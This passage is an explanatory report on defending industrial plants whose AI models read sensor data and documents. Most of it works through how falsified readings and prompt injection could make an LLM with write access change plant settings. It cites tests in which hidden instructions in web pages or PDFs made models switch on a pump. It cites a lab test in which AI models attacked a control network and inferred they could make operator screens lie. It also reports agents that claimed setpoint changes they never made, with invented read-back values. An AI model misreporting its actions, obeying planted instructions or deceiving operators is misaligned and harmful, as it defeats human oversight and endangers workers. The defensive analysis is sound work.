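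The program that connected Claude to the SCADA system worked as its developers intended, so fixing a bug would not have prevented the pump command. A filter that compared the PDF's visible text with the text that software extracts from it could have held the file, because the two differed. That check would not catch an instruction written openly in the notes field of a work order. A range check on the model's output would not have stopped the command, since "on" is a valid value for a pump. A rule against running the pump in that phase of production would have stopped it, as would removing the assistant's permission to change values.

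In November 2025, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* by veganmosfet tested a similar attack on six models, using a simpler agent and another imitation SCADA system. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained invisible instructions. All six models switched on the pump. The smallest had 4 billion parameters and ran on a local computer, and the most capable was GPT-5.

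One hidden text worked on all four open models, the largest with 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a text written specifically for it, and GPT-5 took the most effort. The write function's description included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment, but this did not prevent the change in any of the six cases.

The attacks succeeded against all six models, but their success rate is unknown because the blogger did not report the number of attempts. The blogger wrote that reliable attacks on GPT-5 would take more time, which suggests that the one in the demonstration did not always work. The agent also had no permission step, so it was easier to misuse than a product that asks before each change. The blogger advises removing the agent's write functions and also disabling writing in the SCADA system itself, because instructions to the model are only a soft barrier.

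### Injection tests on later models

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pump test on the newer models, but two tests from 2026 cover indirect prompt injection on other kinds of task.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met a test of concealment. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent.

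Rates this low can still matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts against the most resistant model (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and about an even chance in eight attempts against the least resistant. Participants had an advantage because they could see the agent's whole conversation, but injections that worked against the most resistant models also worked against others 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

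Success rates were much higher in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), in tests that included legal filings and confidential e-mails.

| Model | Indirect injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65–66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58–59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% |
| OSS-120B | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10–13% |

*Ranges cover two agent frameworks, the software that connects the model to its tools.*

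The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. OSS-120B did better than the GPT models partly because it could process less text and so missed some of the injections. In a plant, a model that misses an injection for this reason might also miss a safety note in the same document.

Neither test connected an agent to plant software. Watson and colleagues used industrial documents, and average success rates ranged from 59 per cent for customs classification to 70 per cent for quality-control reports and product descriptions. Their tasks involved writing and classifying documents rather than operating equipment. Based on both tests, newer models would probably still switch on the pump in some attempts, but the results are not enough to estimate how many.

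### A spray-coating machine that takes spoken commands

An LLM with write access can also make a harmful change without an attacker. The interface in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* has no safety check between the model and the controller. Before installing it on a spray-coating machine, the researchers tested it on a Siemens PLC with four parameters: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. They gave five models the same 50 typed commands, each affecting one to four parameters.

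Three versions of GPT-5 each carried out 48 or 49 commands correctly, and two open models each carried out 45. In total, the five models failed on 15 of 250 commands.

| Error | Times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a minus sign | 9 | A cut of 10 in speed became a rise of 10 |
| Made the change twice | 3 | A rise of 20 became 40 |
| Misread the verb | 2 | A drop of 5 became a speed of 5 |
| Misused a function | 1 | A speed of 30 became a rise of 30 |
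| Asked for confirmation | 1 | The model did nothing until the user answered |

*One command involved two errors.*

The operator's words were harmless in all of these cases, so a filter on the prompt would have passed them. Many of the wrong values would also pass a range check. Operators could catch some of these errors if the software showed them the old and new values before making the change. The scoring counted the request for confirmation as a failure, although asking may be the best response to an unclear command on a machine that can injure someone.

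The finished machine has a robot arm that sprays polymer onto bundles of cable. An operator speaks a command, a speech-recognition model turns it into text, and an LLM chooses the changes. The machine then reports aloud what it has done. If the speech-recognition model transcribes the command incorrectly, the operator may find out only after coating has begun.

The test results do not apply directly to this machine, because its model, with 8 billion parameters, is smaller than either of the open models tested, and the test commands were typed rather than spoken. The paper does not report how often the machine itself mishears or misinterprets an operator.

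Fixed code could check proposed values against the minimum and maximum that the machine already stores for each process parameter. But operators can also start sequences, such as coating or cleaning the nozzle. A sequence has no numerical range, so a check on it would need the machine state.

The LLM's basic instructions also contain the machine's network address and any login details it needs. An injection could therefore expose the login by making the model reveal its instructions, even if the model never made an unsafe change. The connecting software could store those details instead, so that the model never receives them.

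### Stuxnet and the recorded pressure readings

Stuxnet is the best-known case of an attack designed to show operators normal readings while equipment was in danger. It targeted thousands of centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two separate attacks. Only the earlier one, which raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, replayed recorded readings.

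The centrifuges at Natanz were unreliable, so a protection system isolated any that vibrated and used exhaust valves to release excess pressure. Each controller could manage up to 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet's code ran inside the controller, between the signals from the equipment and the ordinary control program, and passed the signals through unchanged until the attack began.

According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, the code then waited for steady operation, which could take about 30 days. It recorded 21 snapshots of the signals, one second apart. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop while it closed valves around the centrifuges and the real pressure rose. The attack could last about two hours before the code reset itself.

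The operators' screens, the alarm software and the ordinary control program all received the recording. If the plant had used an AI model that took its data from the controller, the model would have received it too. An input filter in front of the model would have had no live readings to compare with the recording.

A filter could detect the recording because each value repeated exactly 21 seconds later. On the example tank, random noise makes it very unlikely that even a few dozen real readings would match those from 21 seconds earlier to the millimetre. Checking for repeats takes little computation, but a longer recording would be harder to recognise. Separate pressure instruments with their own wiring and display would be a stronger safeguard.

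Stuxnet may also have falsified pressure readings before they reached the main controller. The exhaust valves had their own small pressure controllers, which should have opened the valves as the pressure rose. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal. If so, even a filter that read the pressure controllers directly would have received false values.

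The later attack raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. The code suspended the ordinary control program, which then stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed those values would have shown the last normal speed. Langner calls it a common misconception that this attack also replayed recorded readings.

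A stuck-value check might not have detected the attack, because the centrifuges normally ran at a constant speed. Timestamps could have helped if they recorded when the controller last read the speed rather than when the SCADA software last requested it. Langner also points out that staff could probably have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

It remains unclear how much damage either attack did. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the centrifuge problems recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the pressure attack succeeded.

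### AI models that attacked a test plant

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a laboratory test in which AI models attacked an industrial control network. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the network was isolated and contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robot arm. The models achieved all eight goals the firm set. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

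In the SCADA test, a model took over the control-room display. It also found a gateway, a computer that passes data between networks. The gateway had open, authorised connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model determined that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie".

Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred the capability for that deception but did not carry it out, and that no operator acted on falsified measurements. People approved every exploit and every action with a possible physical effect. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary and reports that the firm used two leading models, which it did not name.

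For an input filter, the gateway is the most important part of the test. If one gateway carries the tank's level and both flow readings, someone who controls it can falsify all three so that they agree. The filter therefore needs at least one relevant measurement that arrives by another route.

Some defences worked, although the models often found another route when blocked. Firewalls and network segmentation delayed or blocked certain actions, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a remote start of the motor. Like the tank's float switch, this setting does not depend on recognising an attack.

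### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on industrial organisations have mostly used more ordinary methods than falsified readings. The security company Kaspersky listed about 40 attacks in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware or hidden access to computers, and only a few reached machinery, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

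At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder used harmful commands, so the unusual readings that followed would have been accurate. A filter that rejected those readings as impossible would have hidden the damage from an AI model, as with the forced overflow in the SWaT recording.

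The same article describes an older sabotage program, fast16, whose main parts date from 2005. It altered the results of engineering simulations without any sign that something was wrong. One of its mechanisms worked only in simulations of explosion and compression above a density found in nuclear weapon design. A filter on live sensor readings does not check the simulated data that engineers sometimes use to train AI models.

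In at least one recent intrusion, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models as tools against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a SCADA gateway as a potentially critical target. The security firm Dragos investigated and found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the control systems.

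None of these accounts from 2025 and 2026 describes false sensor readings or an attack on the inputs of a plant's AI model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because successfully falsified readings can look like normal operation or a broken instrument, and staff who replace the sensor may never examine the network. Even ordinary intrusions often take time to find. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports a SANS Institute survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, in which 34 per cent had experienced an incident in the past year and organisations caught only 41 per cent of the incidents within 24 hours.

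### How many AI systems can change plant settings

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, presented another of its surveys, on AI in industrial plants, in *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a webcast with the security vendor OPSWAT. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26 per cent of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

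If the figures for write access applied equally to all deployments and pilots, about 10 per cent of the organisations would have an AI system that could change plant settings (0.37 × 0.26). The share would reach 19 per cent if every uncertain case could do so too. These estimates are rough because pilots may have less access than finished systems. Neither the article nor the webcast announcement gives the number of respondents, so the margin of error is unknown. Organisations interested in AI may also have been more likely to take part.

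A large share of the answers were uncertain because the AI software, the cloud service and the control equipment often come from different companies, and none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. A plant can find out by testing whether the AI's account can change a harmless value. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, also recommends checking AI-generated setpoints before they reach the controller.

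When a plant uses a cloud AI model, a filter at the edge of the plant network can check sensor readings before they leave, but not documents that someone uploads directly to the cloud service. The plant would need another filter at the cloud service, or a rule that prevents the model from changing settings after it processes outside text.

### Safeguards in use

Fewer organisations report safeguards for their AI systems than report using AI. Takepoint Research ran a survey on AI in industrial cybersecurity for the security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that just over a third of respondents had controls against manipulation of AI, adversarial inputs or compromised suppliers. Only 7.6 per cent were very confident in those controls on the basis of testing.

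The survey's sponsors sell security products. Its question also combined several kinds of protection, so an organisation that checks its suppliers but filters no inputs could have answered yes. The share that filters inputs is therefore probably lower than a third. Only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Without such a review, a plant can't easily decide which inputs need the strictest filter.

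The published descriptions of Joo and Kim's air-handling plant and of the spray-coating machine give more detail about the commands a model sends than about checks on the data it receives.

A filter that triggers fallback also depends on staff who can run the process without the AI. In the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said their critical processes could continue safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control software. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Security chiefs were more optimistic, and none of those who answered expected production to degrade or stop if attackers compromised all their office computer systems.

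The question about manual mode concerns a more severe failure than the loss of an AI model. If the tank's AI fails, the PLC can still run its ordinary program, and the operators keep their screens. But if the filter raises an alarm because someone has falsified the level reading, the PLC may be using the same false value, and staff would have to check the water level by hand. According to Help Net Security, organisations required plant managers and front-line operators to take part in 58 per cent of their attack exercises, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security staff.

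## Official guidance and engineering designs: the filter as one layer among several

Government agencies recommend combining an input filter with other protections, such as separate networks, limits on what the AI model may do, and a safety system that works without the model. Their advice is based on engineering judgement rather than on measurements of how often each protection stops an attack. Engineers have published designs that follow the same approach, but most have not been tested in a plant. Joo and Kim ran their design on a working air-handling plant, but not under attack.

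### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is the most specific about AI in plants.

| Recommendation | What it could mean at the tank |
|---|---|
| Log and monitor the inputs and outputs of AI components | Staff can look up which level reading led to a pump speed |
| Send data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to it | The plant sends the level to the assistant's server, which cannot connect back |
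| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The PLC's ordinary program takes over if the pump model's forecasts become too inaccurate |
| Keep people involved in critical decisions | An operator approves each new setpoint |
| Keep LLMs out of safety decisions | The assistant has no influence on when the float switch cuts the pump |

The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because these models can invent plausible but false information. They also urge caution with any AI that controls equipment directly, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the machine state could each trigger a human decision.

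The guidance is voluntary and offers little help with building an input filter. The agencies list prompt injection as a risk and advise owners to plan for adversarial inputs, but they do not specify which checks to run on a sensor reading or a document, or what detection rate would be good enough. They also note that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office IT rather than industrial plants.

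The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries published in May, gives more attention to text filters. The agencies recommend validating and cleaning every input to an AI agent and adding filters for prompt injection. They expect such controls to "partially mitigate" common risks, so they also recommend overlapping protections wherever information enters or leaves the system.

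The May guidance concerns AI agents in IT environments and limits them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out changing the setpoint of a tank that can overflow. It also suggests having a second AI agent check each new task against policy, but a plant would need to test this before relying on it. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, an LLM judge sometimes led to more shutdowns than having no check.

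### Zones, conduits and one-way transfer

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. The tank's PLC, level sensor and pump might form one zone, the historian another and the LLM assistant a third. The conduit between the historian and the assistant could then carry level readings but no commands.

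Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants which follow these standards should have "little risk from embedded AI" because a zone blocks all communication that the plant has not explicitly allowed. This should protect against secret or accidental connections. But the plant has to allow the level readings and work orders that the assistant needs, and a false value or hidden instruction can arrive through the same conduit.

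CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that separation can also fail when people bridge an isolated network, configure it wrongly or allow too much traffic between its parts. Zero trust means checking the identity and context of each access request instead of trusting everything inside a network. CISA and four other US departments and agencies wrote the guide for control networks in general rather than for AI.

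They describe plant networks as mostly one-way, with data flowing out and few connections coming in. A data diode enforces this in hardware by letting data pass in only one direction. If a diode separates the tank from the assistant, the assistant cannot send a setpoint to the PLC through that connection, whatever instructions it reads. However, the diode does not stop false readings from reaching the assistant. It also blocks useful commands, so a plant that wants AI to adjust its equipment from outside cannot use a diode on that connection.

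The direction of transfer affects where each filter should go. A sensor filter on the plant's side of the diode can use every reading, compare it with the PLC's other signals and trigger another measurement. On the other side, it has only the data sent through the diode. Work orders and manuals usually start on the business network, so a text filter belongs there, beside the assistant.

The April guide also recommends finer controls, down to separate read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. The assistant might read the tank's level and change its setpoint, for example, but have no access to the limit on pump speed.

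Most plant networks still operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Its guide prioritizes digital signatures, which let the receiver check who sent a value and whether anyone changed it on the way. Encryption hides the value but can add delay. If a certificate expires, a plant that only signs its readings can keep running because the values are still readable. Engineers then have to decide whether the filter should reject unsigned readings or only flag them.

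### Seven layers around the tank

Put in order from the source of the data to the equipment, the protections might look like this:

| Layer | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Authenticated sources | Software checks the signature on each reading and the account behind each work order |
| Network separation | Only listed computers can exchange data with the PLC |
| Input filter | Software compares the level with the flows and checks documents for hidden instructions |
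| Model with limited permissions | The assistant can propose one setpoint and change nothing else |
| Output check | Fixed code compares the proposed setpoint with limits and the machine state |
| Controller limits | The PLC refuses a setpoint above 2.6 metres |
| Independent safety system | The float switch cuts the pump at 2.8 metres |

The information each layer uses matters more than the order of the layers. The PLC and the output check, for instance, may both take their maximum level from the same engineering database. If someone changes that maximum from 2.6 to 2.9 metres, both layers will accept the new value. The float switch will still cut the pump at 2.8 metres, because it is physically mounted at that height in the tank.

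### Checks between the model and the controller

Michael Hoffman of SANS recommends four checks on AI-generated setpoints, according to Help Net Security. Software should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag values outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. Control systems already check operators' entries against equipment limits, so part of this work may only require connecting to existing code.

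A cap on the rate of change helps even when the other checks miss an error. If the setpoint can rise by at most 10 centimetres an hour, a wrong change from 2.0 to 2.5 metres takes five hours, which gives staff most of a shift to notice it. But a correct change takes just as long unless an operator makes it by another route.

In the air-handling plant that Joo and Kim described in October 2026, LLM agents can change a setpoint only through a layer of code that checks permission, range, recent human changes and rate of change. If a command passes, the code writes the new value, reads it back and records the command. It also records the commands it refuses.

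In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to this layer, which refused 25. Fifteen of those were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one changed a setpoint too much in a single step. Some refusals were to be expected, because the agents knew their goal but not which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. Eleven of the 15 forbidden attempts were to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documents advise adjusting together with another setpoint, so an agent can overstep its permissions by following sensible advice.

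During the runs, setpoints changed only through the layer, and the agents still usually reached their target. This is good evidence that fixed code can confine a cooperative but mistaken agent without making it useless. Joo and Kim did not test an attack, so the runs do not show what would happen if someone falsified the readings or planted instructions in the plant's journal.

The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and it invented read-back values for four of them. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. Operators should therefore rely on the layer's log rather than the agent's account.

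Better inputs may reduce the number of claims a model invents. In two runs, software put the current readings in each prompt and asked again for a tool call if the model answered without one. Between 31 and 38 per cent of the model's factual claims lacked support in those runs, against 47 to 59 per cent in comparable runs. The two runs were also shorter, so the improvement may have had another cause.

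*ADMITBench*, the evaluation method for industrial advice that Misra and colleagues published in August 2026, applies a similar sequence of checks. A proposed action must pass five gates:

| Gate | What it checks | A failure at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record of the proposed action is complete and valid | The advice does not name the tank |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | The advice relies on a level reading from an hour ago |
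| T2 | The model has understood the relevant hazard | The model treats a leak as normal use |
| T3 | Authority and procedures allow the action | The model changes a setpoint it may only recommend |
| T4 | The predicted physical effects are acceptable | The tank would overflow within the period checked |

Two more stages, T5 and T6, rank the actions that pass by their usefulness and keep a record for auditors. For an action that passes all five gates, the total score is:

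A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

Each s is a score between 0 and 1 for the stage with the same number. Suppose advice to fill the tank relies on an hour-old level reading, so s₁ = 0, but scores 1 on everything else. *ADMITBench* gives this advice no score because it failed T1, whereas a plain weighted average would give it a seemingly good 0.85.

The method judges evidence by its source, so a model cannot make a stale reading trustworthy by describing it as reliable. It also distinguishes three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing changes for a person to approve, and acting within fixed limits. In one test case for a distillation column, the model lacks the authority to act, and the only correct response is to pass the problem to someone else.

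Misra and colleagues have released test profiles for two types of equipment but no results for any AI model. They wrote both profiles themselves, so nobody yet knows how well the method transfers to plants that other people describe. The method's result also depends on the profile and the data, so if the profile treats a falsified level reading as trustworthy, advice based on that reading can pass every gate.

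### Tracing a slowly falsified level

Suppose the water in the tank is at its setpoint of 2 metres. An attacker makes the reported level drop below the real one by another 0.1 millimetres every second. The pump model recommends one extra litre of flow a second to keep the reported level at 2 metres, so the real level rises by 36 centimetres an hour.

Signed readings would expose the attack if the attacker is changing values on the network between the sensor and the PLC. They would not help if the attacker has altered the sensor's calibration, because the sensor would then sign false values. Network separation might keep the attacker away from both that network and the sensor, but not if they already control a computer that is allowed to exchange data with the PLC.

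If the false readings reach the input filter, its simple checks will pass them because the change at each reading is a hundredth of the sensor's normal noise and the reported level stays well within its range. A flow balance works better. With accurate meters, the level it gives differs from the reported level by 20 centimetres after 33 minutes, which is enough for an alarm. But if the attacker also controls the outflow meter, they can remove this difference by reporting an outflow of 21 litres a second instead of 20.

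If the filter misses the attack, the next three layers offer little protection. Limited permissions do not help, because the model is meant to set the pump speed. The output check accepts an extra litre a second because the change is small. The PLC compares its high-level limit with the same false reading.

The float switch cuts the pump when the real level reaches 2.8 metres, about two hours and 13 minutes after the attack began. If the switch is stuck, the tank overflows about half an hour later. A person who looks into the tank at any time before then could prevent the overflow. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

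### Tracing a work order with a hidden instruction

The second input is a work order for an inspection hatch 2.4 metres up the tank wall. A technician will have the hatch open. The order's notes field contains an instruction for the assistant to raise the setpoint from 2.0 to 2.5 metres, which is above the hatch.

Authentication identifies the account that wrote the note, but the account may be stolen or its owner may be the attacker. A provenance rule that rejects setpoints taken from notes fields is more useful, because it stops the instruction even if the account is valid. Without such a rule, the text reaches the input filter, which may recognise an instruction to an AI model but could easily pass one that reads like a normal maintenance request.

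Suppose the filter passes the note and the assistant follows it. If the assistant has read-only access, or a data diode blocks its commands, it can only give an operator bad advice. If it has write access, the setpoint goes to the output check. The range check accepts 2.5 metres because the permitted maximum is 2.6. A rule that compares commands with the machine state could refuse the change if a sensor reports that the hatch is open. Hoffman's approval step would also let a person stop the change, though someone who approves requests out of habit might not.

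The PLC's own limit allows a setpoint of 2.5 metres. With a net inflow of 10 litres a second, the water reaches the open hatch in less than seven minutes. The float switch does not respond, because it is 40 centimetres above the hatch. It protects against an overflow at the top of the tank and was not designed for work at an open hatch. The plant would need a separate safeguard for that job, such as locking the pump off while the technician works.

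### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of several layers. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks, multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so together they would miss 1 per cent. This is correct only if their failures are independent. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If both checks rely on the same level sensor, an attack that gets past the first may always get past the second. The second factor is then 1, and the pair misses 10 per cent of attacks, the same as one check alone. If instead each check catches everything the other misses, the pair misses nothing.

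Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that in 5 per cent of attacks, the attacker falsifies the shared sensor's readings so well that every check relying on them fails. In the other 95 per cent, each check independently misses 5.3 per cent, so each check still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall.

| Protection | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One check that uses the shared sensor | 10% |
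| Two such checks | 5.3% |
| Three such checks | 5.0% |
| Two such checks and an independent one that misses 10% | 0.5% |

A third check on the same sensor removes almost none of the remaining misses, but an independent check of the same quality removes nine-tenths of them. So a plant with two software checks on the level reading would gain more from a second sensor with its own wiring than from a third algorithm.

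Text filters can share weaknesses too. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may both react to harmful-looking wording and miss a harmful request that is calmly worded. A provenance rule fails for different reasons, so adding one to a classifier should help more than adding a second classifier.

These percentages also hold only if attacks arrive in fixed proportions. An attacker who finds one input that gets past every layer can use it each time, as Dorzhiev's robot experiment showed with two disguises. The average miss rate on the test collection is then a poor measure of the danger.

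False alarms also add up across layers. If two sensor checks each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the tank's readings, the filter may raise up to 173 false flags a day, compared with 86 for one check. Engineers could require both checks to flag a reading before the filter acts. This would reduce false flags, but the filter would miss attacks that only one check detects. If the checks missed attacks independently, the filter would miss 19 per cent of them instead of 10. A reasonable compromise is to alert staff when either check flags a reading, and to replace or reject the reading only when both do.

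### Delay

Together, the checks must finish while there is still time to prevent harm. At the tank's fastest filling rate of 6 millimetres a second, the water takes 33 seconds to rise from the permitted maximum of 2.6 metres to the float switch at 2.8 metres. An LLM check that takes 14 seconds, like the proxy for security logs, would use nearly half of that time. If an operator needs two minutes to approve a command to stop the pump, the float switch will act first.

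Slow checks suit documents and planned setpoint changes, while fast, fixed code should handle sensor readings. Stopping a pump should not have to wait for either kind of check. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet a plant's timing requirements, and that this matters more when the systems take part in control. They recommend testing an AI system for delay before using it.

### Maintenance and changes

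A filter's limits can become wrong when the plant changes. If engineers fit a larger pump, for example, the level in a tank may genuinely rise faster than the old rate limit allows. CISA's April guide recommends a formal review of every change to a control system. Engineers check whether the change is technically sound, and others assess its effects on safety, operations and maintenance. Staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change.

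This process is slower than updating office software, which is a problem for text filters because attackers can change their wording in minutes. A plant can reduce the problem by keeping the two kinds of filter separate, so that staff can update a text filter on the business network often while changes to the tank's level limits wait for the full review. Staff should still test each new version of the text filter on ordinary work orders, since an update that blocks half of them could delay urgent repairs.

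For an anomaly detector that learns from normal data, the guide recommends choosing training periods that include every way the plant normally runs. For the tank, these might include a cleaning day and a dry summer week, so that the filter does not treat either as an attack.

Fallback also needs maintenance, partly because it can depend on a few people. In the SANS practitioner survey reported by Help Net Security, 68 per cent said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Ordinary automation can also fail on a bad input. At the plant Joo and Kim describe, a humidity reading stuck at 0 per cent once triggered a chain of equipment stops.

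### Who may override a filter

A filter that blocks a genuine reading or an urgent command can create danger, so someone on shift needs a way to bypass it. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special temporary accounts that keep a detailed record of their use.

When an operator overrides the filter because they distrust it, returning the tank to its ordinary program or to manual control is usually safer than passing unchecked readings to the AI model. Passing them through removes a protection when the data may be wrong. Authority to override the input filter should not include authority to disable the float switch.

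The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs. Joo and Kim's check for recent human changes is a simple way to give people priority.

### Better filters or no write access

Plants can try to catch more bad inputs, or they can remove the model's power to change anything. For LLMs, the case for removing write access is strong. Attackers who revise their wording get past most published defences, and no filter has a proven upper limit on what it misses. Staff can check an account's permissions more easily than a filter's reliability. In Food Engineering, Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems recommends isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and having people approve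 any changes they suggest.

Removing write access has drawbacks, however. Joo and Kim's agents could not have brought the air into its target band without changing setpoints. In a fast process, waiting for a person may remove most of the benefit of using AI. And if operators copy the assistant's recommendations into the control system without checking them, the model still controls the plant in practice. The risk is then bad advice, which attackers produced more easily than unauthorised actions in Chen and colleagues' tests. Without a filter, a read-only assistant would still receive the false maximum level or the hidden instruction.

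The argument for better filters is stronger for sensor data. The slowly falsified level reading would mislead the operators and the PLC even if the plant had no AI model. A flow balance or a second sensor would help all of them, but removing the LLM assistant's write access would not correct the reading.

A plant could also give the assistant limited write access, such as permission to change one setpoint within a narrow range, and withdraw it whenever the assistant has just read a document from outside the plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access in phases. A plant could first let the assistant propose setpoints for the tank without sending them, and record what the operators did instead. After a few months, staff would know how often its proposals were better than the operators' choices and how often they were dangerous, and could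 judge whether write access was worth the risk.
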